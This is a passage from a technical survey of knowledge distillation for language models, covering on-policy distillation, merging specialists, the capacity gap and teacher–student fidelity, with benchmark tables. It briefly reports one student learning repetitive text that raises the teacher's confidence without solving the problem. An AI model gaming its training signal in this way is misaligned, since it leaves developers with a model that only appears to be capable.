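The Qwen team also argues that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. After distillation, the share of AIME 2024 problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged. On AIME 2025, distillation raised it from 83.3% to 86.7%. Each competition has 30 problems, so the claim is based on one extra problem solved in each year.

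Thinking Machines ran its own version, first fine-tuning Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with answers from another model, which brought the student to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised this to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing, depending on whether the developer already has the teacher's answers. It based this estimate on the trend from the first 400,000 prompts and never ran the larger fine-tuning job.

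In another experiment, Thinking Machines improved a base model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original base model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computing. According to the company, most of the work in reinforcement learning is searching for a good strategy, and copying a strategy takes little computing once another model has found it. The student also needed very few prompts. It roughly matched the teacher on AIME 2024 after training on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem.

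Distillation doesn't always beat reinforcement learning. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, distilled the 32-billion-parameter student of R1 into the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average over six mathematics and coding tests rose from 38.8 to 45.8, which closed about a third of the gap to its teacher. A public model that other developers had trained from the same 7B model with reinforcement learning averaged 50.2. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the two models differ in training data and probably in the amount of compute used. But it shows that the Qwen result depends on the teacher, the student and the quality of the reinforcement learning.

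### Is it the student's text that helps?

Neither Qwen's comparison nor Thinking Machines' isolates the effect of using the student's own text, because on-policy distillation differs from ordinary fine-tuning in two other ways. It gives the student the teacher's probabilities instead of plain text, and it uses reverse KL instead of forward KL.

Piskorz and colleagues varied these choices separately. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter ones on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems. The students trained on either their own text or the teacher's, using either forward or reverse KL over the full vocabulary. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text. The direction of KL made a much bigger difference. Students trained with forward KL scored between 71% and 73% in every setting, while those trained with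 reverse KL scored between 35% and 72%.

The reverse KL did better on the student's own text, which supports the usual practice of pairing the two. But a developer who has the teacher's full distribution can use the forward KL on saved answers, which takes less compute because the student doesn't have to keep generating text during training. The forward KL also led to larger gains when students had several attempts at each problem, which is consistent with how it tends to favor coverage.

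Student-written text did have one consistent benefit. On Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, it helped students solve harder versions than they had trained on. This advantage often disappeared after further reinforcement learning. Piskorz and colleagues report broadly the same results on tasks that need longer reasoning. Their 1-billion-parameter students are much smaller than the systems that now use on-policy distillation most heavily.

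### Merging specialists into one model

Developers increasingly use the method to combine skills rather than to shrink a model. Reinforcement learning on coding can weaken a model's writing, and training on all tasks at once can make them interfere with one another. Many laboratories now train a separate specialist for each domain and distil them all into one student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that these teachers are usually the same size as the student. They are copies of the same model, each trained further in one domain.

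During the merge, the student answers each prompt and only the specialist for that prompt's domain scores the answer, so adding specialists doesn't increase the compute needed to score it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a merge of more than ten specialists, which replaced the mixed reinforcement learning DeepSeek had used for its previous model. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a merge of twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes a merge of seven.

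Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) and Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) list scores for both the specialists and the merged model, and the table shows selected scores from each. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, Terminal Bench covers command-line tasks, GDPval covers office work, and BrowseComp requires difficult web searches. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT mathematics tournament, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions.

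| Model and test | Before | Specialist | Merged | Share of specialist's score | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo: HMMT 2025 | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 102% | 132% |
| MiMo: LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 101% | 112% |
| MiMo: SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 99% | 88% |
| MiMo: BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 88% | 32% |
| Nemotron: Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 108% | 173% |
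| Nemotron: SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 99% | 88% |
| Nemotron: GDPval | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 94% | 86% |
| Nemotron: BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 87% | 67% |
| Nemotron: LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 96% | 32% |
| Nemotron: Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 83% | 17% |

The merged models keep at least 83% of every specialist's score, partly because their scores started close to the specialists'. They closed between 17% and 173% of the gap, but several gaps are only five or six points, so small differences in score change these percentages a lot. Some of MiMo's gains may also come from reinforcement learning, because by default Xiaomi combined the teacher's token scores with a reward for the quality of the whole answer.

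Merging can also weaken abilities a model already had. MiMo had no specialist that was better than the student at creative writing, so an earlier copy of the student served as the teacher. The merged model's creative writing score still fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

Much of the variation seems to depend on how the specialist gained its advantage. The search specialist behind MiMo's low BrowseComp figure was trained by fine-tuning, while the specialists that the model matched or nearly matched were trained with reinforcement learning. Nvidia's specialist for academic questions was trained on a large collection of worked solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the student had not been trained on. If the student never attempts the kind of reasoning in those solutions, the specialist has nothing useful to score.

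Nvidia dealt with this by briefly fine-tuning the student on samples of the specialists' training data before the merge. This warm-up raised the share of the gap that the student closed from 31% to 86% on GDPval and from 10% to 67% on BrowseComp. The high rates in the table therefore depend substantially on ordinary off-policy training. The warm-up made little difference on Humanity's Last Exam.

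The Xiaomi researchers who developed the method ran a more controlled comparison (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *MOPD*). They started from one 30-billion-parameter model and tried several ways of giving it skills in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. The figures are average gap recovery rates across the three domains.

| Method | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| On-policy distillation from three specialists | 94% |
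| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% |
| Arithmetic on the specialists' weight changes | 86% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

On-policy distillation closed between 91% and 95% of the gap in every domain, so no skill suffered badly. Its lead over joint reinforcement learning is small, though, and it scored higher on only three of the five tests. It also needed far fewer training samples, about 25,000 to 30,000 for instruction following and software engineering instead of 150,000 or more, but each specialist had already used that many in its own training. The clearest advantage may be that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and when one run fails the others can continue.

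The same approach can restore skills that a model has lost. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that when developers ran several stages of reinforcement learning in sequence, later stages damaged skills the model had learned in earlier ones. They finished with a round of on-policy distillation, using saved copies of the model from those earlier stages as teachers.

Thinking Machines measured the effect on a smaller scale. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and ordinary chat, which raised the model's score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then recovered most of the lost skill, bringing the instruction-following score back to 83%, while the score on company questions rose to 41%.

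Developers may be able to avoid some of this damage by using a lower learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each weight adjustment. Piskorz and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on this rate. At the lower of two rates, students' average scores on unrelated tests changed by at most 1.3 points, but at the higher rate they fell by 11 to 14 points, regardless of the training text's source.

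### How much of the teacher's distribution to use

Developers disagree about whether the teacher should score only the token the student chose or also provide its probabilities for the alternatives. If it scores only the chosen token, the score depends heavily on which token the student happened to pick. DeepSeek found that this often made training unstable, so it used the teacher's probabilities for the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. To save memory, it stored the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the logits from it when needed.

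Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion. In its preliminary tests, matching the full distribution, or only its most likely tokens, brought no improvement and consistently lowered scores on some agent tasks, including Terminal Bench. Nvidia tentatively suggests that the teacher's probabilities become unreliable in situations the teacher would never have reached itself, so copying all of them adds noise. Ma and colleagues found little difference between the methods. Using single tokens closed 94% of the gap, and using the 64 most likely tokens closed 91%. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes better results with several candidate tokens for a document-reading student model of only 0.8 billion parameters.

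These projects differ in their tasks, models and software, so their results may not conflict. The direction of KL isn't settled either. Most of these merges use the reverse KL, but *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a merge of four specialists with the forward KL, computed on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, with all other tokens grouped into one.

### When training breaks down

One very unlikely token can produce a huge penalty, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Ma and colleagues cap each token's score at 5 in either direction. In the second stage of the merge that *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes, Nvidia replaces the teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student, so no score can fall below the logarithm of 0.8, about −0.22. In the earlier example, the bad approach would score −0.21 instead of −2.81.

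Such limits don't always prevent failure. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model from outside the student's line of training. With single-token scores, the student's accuracy on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5 to 51.6. With scores for the 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed at around step 18, and the final model solved less than 1% of the problems. At the start, the outside teacher's distribution was almost five times as far from the student's as the specialist's was, measured by reverse KL. The next section examines when such mismatches make a teacher harmful.

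Even a suitable teacher becomes less useful late in a long attempt. Liu and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter student of R1 begin AIME problems and the 32-billion-parameter student finish them. The more the small model had written, the less often the large one reached the right answer. The large model also became less confident about the next token, although it stayed much more confident when continuing its own text. Some of the drop in accuracy is expected because a longer opening contains more mistakes to correct. But the drop in confidence directly weakens the training signal, because a teacher that assigns similar probabilities to many continuations can't separate good ones from bad ones.

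This limits the benefit of training on longer answers. Liu and colleagues distilled the 1.5-billion-parameter model with different maximum answer lengths and tested it on three years of AIME problems.

| Longest answer in training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 42.9 | 33.3 | 32.9 |
| 9,000 tokens | 45.8 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| 16,000 tokens | 44.2 | 33.8 | 34.2 |
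| 39,000 tokens | 43.3 | 32.1 | 30.0 |

The longest setting scored two to four points below the best one on every test. The differences are consistent but small, since 2.5 points is six answers out of 240 (30 problems with eight attempts each).

Liu and colleagues propose an extra reward for tokens that make the teacher more confident about what comes next. This keeps the student closer to text that the teacher can judge. The reward raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average by 2.6 points and the smaller student's AIME 2026 score at the longest setting from 30.0 to 34.9. But at 3,000 tokens, where the teacher was still reliable, it lowered scores on all three tests. When the reward was too strong, the student learned to write repetitive text that raised the teacher's confidence without solving the problem.

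Agents that use tools pose another problem because their tasks can take many turns and vary greatly in length. Nvidia found it inefficient to run whole tasks alongside ordinary reasoning problems during the merge, so for most agent tasks it had the student write one turn at a time. It isn't yet clear whether training on complete attempts would work better.

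## Why can a stronger teacher produce a worse student?

When Ma and colleagues replaced their specialist mathematics teacher model with a much larger and stronger one, their student got worse. Researchers use the term "capacity gap" for this pattern, in which improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse. Cho and Hariharan reported it for image classifiers in 2019, and *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) describes the same problem in language models as "large teacher, poor student".

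### Apple's scaling law

Busbridge and colleagues at Apple wanted to predict how good a student would be before anyone trained it. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teacher's full distribution, and some were larger than their teachers. The researchers judged every model by its cross-entropy loss on text it hadn't seen, where lower is better. Their formula is

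Student loss = L + L^(−c₀) · [1 + (L / (d₁ · U))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁ · f₁) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L | The teacher's own loss |
| U | The loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same number of tokens |
| N, D | The student's parameters, and the tokens it trains on during distillation |
| A, B, α, β, γ | Constants that set how much extra parameters and tokens help the student copy its teacher |
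| d₁ | The ratio of L to U at which the teacher's influence changes |
| f₁ | How gradual that change is |
| c₀, c₁ | How steeply the difficulty of copying depends on the teacher's loss |

The formula adds the teacher's loss to a penalty for imperfect copying. The penalty shrinks towards zero as the student's parameters and data grow without limit, because such a student would match its teacher. It also shrinks towards zero for a very bad teacher, because random guesses are easy to copy. As the teacher improves, its loss falls and the penalty rises.

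If a teacher's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.4 while the penalty grows from 0.1 to 0.2, the student's loss falls from 2.7 to 2.6. If the teacher's loss then falls to 2.2 and the penalty grows to 0.5, the student's loss rises back to 2.7. In the experiments, the KL divergence between teacher and student always grew as the teacher got better, which fits this account.

The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it. But its penalty is always positive, so it can't predict a student loss lower than the teacher's, which some students in the experiments achieved.

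### A gap in learning ability

Neither the teacher's size nor the amount of text it trained on appears in the formula. To check this, Busbridge and colleagues kept the students the same and compared small teachers trained for longer with large teachers trained for less time. Teachers with the same loss produced equally good students.

Earlier work had described the gap in terms of size. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) studied students made by removing weights from their teachers, and found that the best teacher size grows roughly in proportion to the student's size. According to Busbridge and colleagues, this is a special case that holds when every teacher has the most efficient balance of size and training data. In general, the gap is in learning ability, which includes both what a model can represent and how well training can find a good solution.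 A student with more parameters or more training text has a lower U, so it can make use of a better teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues also prove that a capacity gap can arise in a much simpler setting, where each model is a weighted sum of fixed building blocks. A cap limits the model's total strength, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients. Suppose the target uses three blocks, with coefficients 3, 2 and 2. The student can use only the first two, and the cap is 3.

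| Blocks the teacher can use | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 2.09 | 2.09 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.23 |

The teacher with three blocks gets closest to the target. But to fit the third block under the cap, it has to lower its first two coefficients from 2.50 and 1.66 to 2.18 and 1.46. The student copies the lower coefficients and can't use the third block, so it ends up further from the target than it would with the two-block teacher. Busbridge and colleagues believe the same principle applies to neural networks, which their proof doesn't cover.

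### When ordinary training is better

The law also predicts that distillation beats ordinary training only under two conditions. The student's token or compute budget must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have other uses that justify training it.

Distillation loses its advantage above the threshold because ordinary training keeps improving a model until it reaches the lowest loss possible for its size. A distilled student reaches that loss only if it has exactly the right teacher. Any other teacher gives the student a slightly wrong target, and more data only helps it match that target more closely.

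If the budget must also cover training the teacher, ordinary training always gives a better student than distillation. A developer who wants one small model and has no teacher should therefore train that model directly. Training a teacher makes more sense for a company that will distil a family of students from it or sell access to it.

These results may not carry over to reasoning models. Busbridge and colleagues note that the web text they used is poorly suited to developing and testing reasoning, and that they studied only students trained on the teacher's full output distribution. R1's students started as pretrained models, learned from sampled text, and were graded on their final answers.

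### Small students of strong reasoners

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, looked for a capacity gap in reasoning. They fine-tuned ten students from the Qwen and Llama families on solutions to the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. One experiment compared training on long traces from a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, with training on short solutions from an ordinary model of the same size. The other compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with solutions from one with 3 billion. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

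| Student | Short traces | Long traces | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short traces, and larger ones did better with long traces. The teacher's size had less effect on the small students, and only the smallest one clearly did better with the weaker teacher. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics had much less trouble with long traces than a general model of the same size, which suggests that small students struggle with them partly because they lack background knowledge.

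*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated the Qwen experiments with the same code and data. It added the students' scores before distillation, which the original comparison lacked, and most of the students scored lower after distillation. These students were Instruct models that already had substantial reasoning ability, and the fine-tuning seems to have damaged it, so the table mostly shows which teacher did less harm.

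The original experiment also used only problems that both teachers had solved. This made the comparison of their writing fair, but it removed one of a strong teacher's main advantages, its ability to solve more problems. Kajitsuka and colleagues kept every correct solution and moved to BIG-Bench Hard, a set of puzzle-like tasks such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects. They chose 15 tasks on which the teachers had outscored the students by more than 30 points on average.

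On these tasks, most students improved, and the choice of teacher made little difference on average. Students averaged 67.5% with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 68.0% with a 72-billion-parameter one. Those trained on short traces averaged 68.1%, compared with 69.1% for long ones. The capacity gap still showed up in individual tasks. In the comparison of teacher sizes, the weaker teacher did better with the smallest students on eight of the 11 tasks where distillation reliably helped. In the comparison of trace lengths, the same pattern appeared on only two of ten. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single training run, so small differences on one task don't mean much.

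The stronger teacher produced clearly better students when it could solve many more of the training problems. In a task about closing brackets in the right order, the 72B teacher solved 90 of the 150 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49. The 72B teacher's students scored 18.5 points higher on average. When Kajitsuka and colleagues went back to using only the problems that both teachers had solved, the difference shrank to 3.25 points, so most of the advantage had come from having more correct examples.

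The ranking becomes harder to predict with a wider range of teachers. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ-32B did. Weak teachers could also be a poor choice for strong students, and teachers from an unrelated model family often produced worse results. The study found no simple rule based on size or family. For example, Yan and colleagues' small Qwen student did very well with a teacher from an unrelated family.

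### Can the student continue the teacher's solution?

A more direct test of whether a solution suits a student is to give the student the first part and see if it can finish. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 correct solutions. They showed the student the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each solution and had it complete the rest four times from each point. A Qwen3 student with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% for one with 1.7 billion and 91.9% for one with 4 billion.

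Half of the solutions were chosen because they were difficult for the smallest student. It completed 48% of those, while the 4B student completed 85%. With a quarter of the solution revealed, the smallest student did 66 points worse on the difficult solutions than on the easy ones. With three-quarters revealed, the gap shrank to 23 points. The smallest student often got stuck on an early step but could complete the rest once the teacher had supplied that step.

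A solution that the student can't continue can still be useful for training. Li, Guo and colleagues trained students on difficult and easy solutions, using either the plain text or the teacher's full distribution with reverse KL. The full distribution raised scores on a separate test by 15.8 points for the difficult solutions and 8.8 for the easy ones. It probably helps because it shows the student other acceptable next steps, some of which may be easier to follow.

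Each student was also distilled from the next model up in size. The 0.6B student gained 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics, the 1.7B student gained 2.6, the 4B student gained nothing and the 8B student lost 1.0. Small students can therefore benefit more than large ones from a teacher one size up. But the two larger students were trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and learns a small addition to them, so size may not be the only reason they gained less.

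### Compatible thinking and new knowledge

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* proposes that this succeeds only if the student and teacher have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher knows something that the student hasn't already had the chance to learn.

Li, Zuo and colleagues measure compatibility with the overlap ratio, which is the share of top-ranked tokens that the teacher and student have in common at each position in the student's text. To test the first condition, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with two different teachers, each with 4 billion parameters and broadly similar scores. One was Alibaba's finished Qwen3-4B model, with its reasoning mode off. The other was the corresponding base model after reinforcement learning, whose reasoning patterns should be closer to those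 of a student that is also a base model. This second teacher had a higher overlap with the student at the start and led to higher student scores. The overlap ratios later converged, but the difference in the students' scores remained.

For the second condition, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its first teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 using the same data. The second teacher was a version of that 7B model that other developers had improved with reinforcement learning. The first teacher helped only a little, while the second produced much larger gains and closed a larger share of the gap between student and teacher. Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. A teacher's higher score alone wasn't enough, because the larger model might only have fitted the same data more closely.

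Li, Zuo and colleagues ran distillation in reverse. They started with JustRL-1.5B, the 1.5B student of R1 after further reinforcement learning had made it much better at mathematics, and distilled it from the version before that training. It lost almost exactly what it had gained. They then used the 7B student of R1 as the teacher instead. Although this teacher scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, the student fell back to the same level, following nearly the same path.

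The first result is expected, since the objective trains the student to copy its earlier self. The second shows that the objective does not reward correct answers. The 7B teacher rewarded the student for writing like a model trained on R1's traces, and a 1.5B model that writes this way solves as many problems as the original 1.5B student did. The two teachers must have assigned almost the same probabilities to JustRL's text, despite their difference in size.

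When JustRL-1.5B was the teacher and the original 1.5B model the student, distillation closed more than 80% of the gap. In successful runs, the overlap ratio between the two models' top tokens rose from about 72% to more than 91%, while in failed runs it hardly changed. The shared tokens held 97% to 99% of both models' probability. Training on these tokens alone worked as well as training on all of the student's top tokens, while training only on the unshared ones worked much worse.

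Researchers disagree about what is wrong with an unsuitable teacher's scores. Li, Zuo and colleagues found that their unsuccessful 7B teacher still gave a randomly chosen correct attempt a higher average score than a randomly chosen incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. They suggest that the 7B teacher's scores for individual tokens pull the student in different directions and largely cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

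In *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3-1.7B-Base from two finished Qwen3 models that they had improved with reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter teacher averaged 65.4 on seven mathematics tests, and the 1.7-billion-parameter teacher averaged 50.2. During training, the stronger teacher tended to give higher scores to the student's wrong answers than to its right ones. The weaker teacher started out the same way but recovered.

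The effect on the final scores was modest, with the student rising from 4.5 to 28.1 under the weaker teacher and to 26.7 under the stronger one. Wang and colleagues describe the stronger teacher's student as stuck near 2% on AIME 2025 but report 9.4% in their main results, so it isn't clear how serious the failure was.

The stronger teacher produced the better student this time, when the student was the finished Qwen3-1.7B instead of the base model. With a cap on the token scores, the stronger teacher's student averaged 34.4 on four competitions, and the weaker teacher's averaged 33.4. The difference is small, but it suggests that the right teacher depends on how much training the student has already had.

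### Warming up the student

If the problem is a mismatch, one solution is to bring the student closer to the teacher first. Li, Zuo and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B, the less compatible teacher in their earlier experiment. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 200,000 of its answers before starting on-policy distillation. The student began on-policy distillation with much higher overlap with the teacher, trained more smoothly and finished with better scores than a student that had skipped the fine-tuning.

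Nvidia's merge also benefited from a warm-up, so the method seems to work, though the reason is less certain. The student with the warm-up had seen 200,000 more of the teacher's answers than the other student, so some of its advantage may have come from the extra training rather than from better compatibility. To separate these effects, the researchers would have to train both students on the same number of the teacher's answers.

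They also raised the student's scores by wording the prompts as in the teacher's own training, without changing the problems. Using problems the teacher had trained on helped too, but it made the student's answers less varied, so the researchers recommend mixing in other problems.

### Mixing and rewriting traces

Li, Yue and colleagues proposed training small students on a mixture of one long trace for every four short ones. Their 3B Qwen student averaged 45.9 with the mixture, compared with 43.4 with short traces alone and 40.3 with long ones alone. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers gave 45.8, about six points more than either teacher alone.

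Kajitsuka and colleagues found a different explanation for these gains. The students trained on mixed data had updated their weights after every 20 examples and the others after every two, so the mixed-data students had made a tenth as many updates. When the training itself is harmful, fewer updates do less damage. With the same settings, a 7B student trained on the large teacher's solutions did at least as well as one trained on the mixture. The researchers didn't repeat this check on the 3B student, but there is now little reason to credit the mixture itself.

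Rewriting traces to suit the student has better support. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) had the student write several drafts for each question, using supplied documents. Another model then improved a correct draft or repaired a wrong one. The researchers kept the candidate that led an untrained copy of the student to give the right answer the highest probability.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
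|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 |
| The student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 |
| Rewritten traces | 58.4 | 68.6 |

Both tests require combining facts from several documents, but the training questions came only from MuSiQue. Compared with training on the answers alone, rewriting added only two points on MuSiQue but more than 20 on the unfamiliar test, where training on the answers alone had lowered the score. The comparison doesn't include traces that a stronger model wrote from scratch, so we can't tell from it whether starting from the student's own drafts is better than using a good teacher's reasoning.

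*TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. Wang kept 5,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but replaced the reasoning with new traces in the style of the student's own Qwen family. The student's scores on two coding tests rose by 3.7 and 7.1 points. The evidence is weak because each result comes from one training run, and the score of the student trained on the original traces swung by more than 30 points during training. Wang also promotes a service that sells such traces. A student trained on traces and answers from a strong Qwen model did much worse than both of the others, so a familiar style wasn't enough.

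### Changing the teacher

Developers can also adapt the teacher to the student. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) reports that distilling the teacher towards the student destroys the teacher's ability to reason. It instead uses reinforcement learning to reward the teacher for moving closer to the student at the points that matter most and for leaving out unnecessary steps. Students trained by the adapted teacher did better on a range of reasoning tests than those trained by the original.

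An older solution, which Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed in 2020, is to use a "teacher assistant" of intermediate size. The large teacher trains the assistant, which then trains the student. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a variation in which the student starts with a weak teacher and moves on to stronger ones, because a teacher that suits it at the beginning may have little left to teach it later. Wang and colleagues' results fit this idea, since the stronger teacher produced slightly better results than the weaker one once the student was a finished model. But they compared two separate students rather than moving one student from the weaker teacher to the stronger.

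A developer could even choose a different teacher for each token. *Compatibility Matters* (2026) compares choosing the most confident teacher with choosing the one whose internal representations best suit the student. Choosing by confidence is risky because a confident teacher can be wrong, and copying a very confident one can make the student's answers less varied. Even a teacher that is both confident and right can be hard to learn from if its representations differ too much from the student's. Choosing by compatibility is also risky, since a teacher that closely resembles the student may have acquired undesirable behaviors in its later training.

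## What is lost when the test scores survive?

A student can match its teacher's score and still give different answers. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 questions right. If they miss the same 20, they are both right or both wrong on every question. If they miss entirely different questions, both are right on 60 and only one is right on the other 40. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right or both wrong on about 68. A developer who replaces a teacher with an equally accurate student could therefore break up to 20 of the 80 cases that used to work, while fixing the same number that didn't.

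### Students that could match their teachers but don't

Stanton and colleagues tested whether students disagree with their teachers because the students are too small. They gave the student the same architecture as the teacher, so it could match the teacher perfectly by learning the same weights. On handwritten digits, a tiny student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test images. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a 20-layer student agreed with its teacher only 77% of the time. When the teacher was an ensemble of five larger networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement. Students of a completely different teacher often agreed with the ensemble nearly as much, so much of that agreement came from general competence.

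The researchers then tested possible causes of the low fidelity. It stayed low with larger students, another architecture, a bigger image collection and film reviews in place of images, and extra training data raised it only slightly. The remaining candidate was the training process. The 20-layer student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the images it trained on after the usual 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000.

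In one experiment, the student started from a blend of random weights and the teacher's finished weights. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student's agreement with the teacher jumped to nearly 100%. Weights that perfectly copied the teacher therefore existed, but ordinary training could not reach them from a random start. Language-model students usually start from pretrained weights, so this explanation may not fully apply to them.

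In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) found that, in most of more than 20 image and text settings, students differed from their teachers by exaggerating the teachers' confidence levels. When an image teacher had low confidence in its answer, the student's confidence was usually even lower. In most of the text settings, when the teacher had high confidence, the student's confidence was even higher.

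Nagarajan and colleagues trace the mismatch between student and teacher to the way training picks up strong patterns before weak ones. Suppose a teacher has learned 90% of a strong pattern and 50% of a weak one when its training stops. A student that trains for just as long on the teacher's outputs learns 90% of the teacher's 90%, or 81% of the strong pattern, but only 50% of the teacher's 50%, or 25% of the weak one. They proved this for linear regression and observed the same tendency in small neural networks. Neglecting weak patterns can improve performance on new data, which is one way a student can outscore a teacher it doesn't match.

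Students with low fidelity to their teachers can still inherit more than the test score. *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* reports that image students can also pick up how their teachers locate objects and which doctored images fool them. Student language models keep recognisable traces of their teachers too. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), a statistical test correctly identified R1 as the teacher of six out of seven R1 students, and it made no false attributions when the researchers removed R1 from the list of candidates.

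### The imitation critique of 2023

In early 2023, developers fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT, and several said their models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained their own imitators with up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of such data. The results impressed them at first, as paid raters judged about 70% of the imitators' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

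The raters mostly liked the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did the same only 13% of the time before training. After training it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20% to 15%, while ChatGPT scored 31%. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so a chattier style may explain part of the drop.

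Narrow imitation worked better. The same model's score rose to 27% after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the test, closing 64% of the gap. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation could copy a specific behaviour or persona but could not cheaply close the broad gap in factual knowledge, coding and problem solving.

Reasoning distillation has overturned Gudibande and colleagues' finding about coding and problem solving, but their finding about facts still holds. R1's students made large gains in both coding and problem solving, and Hu and colleagues needed only 920 traces to close most of the gap in competition mathematics. By then the base models had improved, and the teacher's text contained the reasoning as well as the answer. These gains also fit a view that Gudibande and colleagues endorsed, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's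 knowledge and fine-tuning teaches the model to use it.

### Facts and procedures

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) gave the same tests to R1, its 32-billion-parameter Qwen student and an undistilled model of the same size as the student. Among the tests, SuperGPQA covers 285 graduate subjects, LiveBench's reasoning section contains logic puzzles, and SimpleQA and FreshQA contain factual questions.

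| Test | Undistilled | Student | R1 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.7 | 65.7 | 68.0 | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | 39.4 | 62.6 | 68.7 | 79% |
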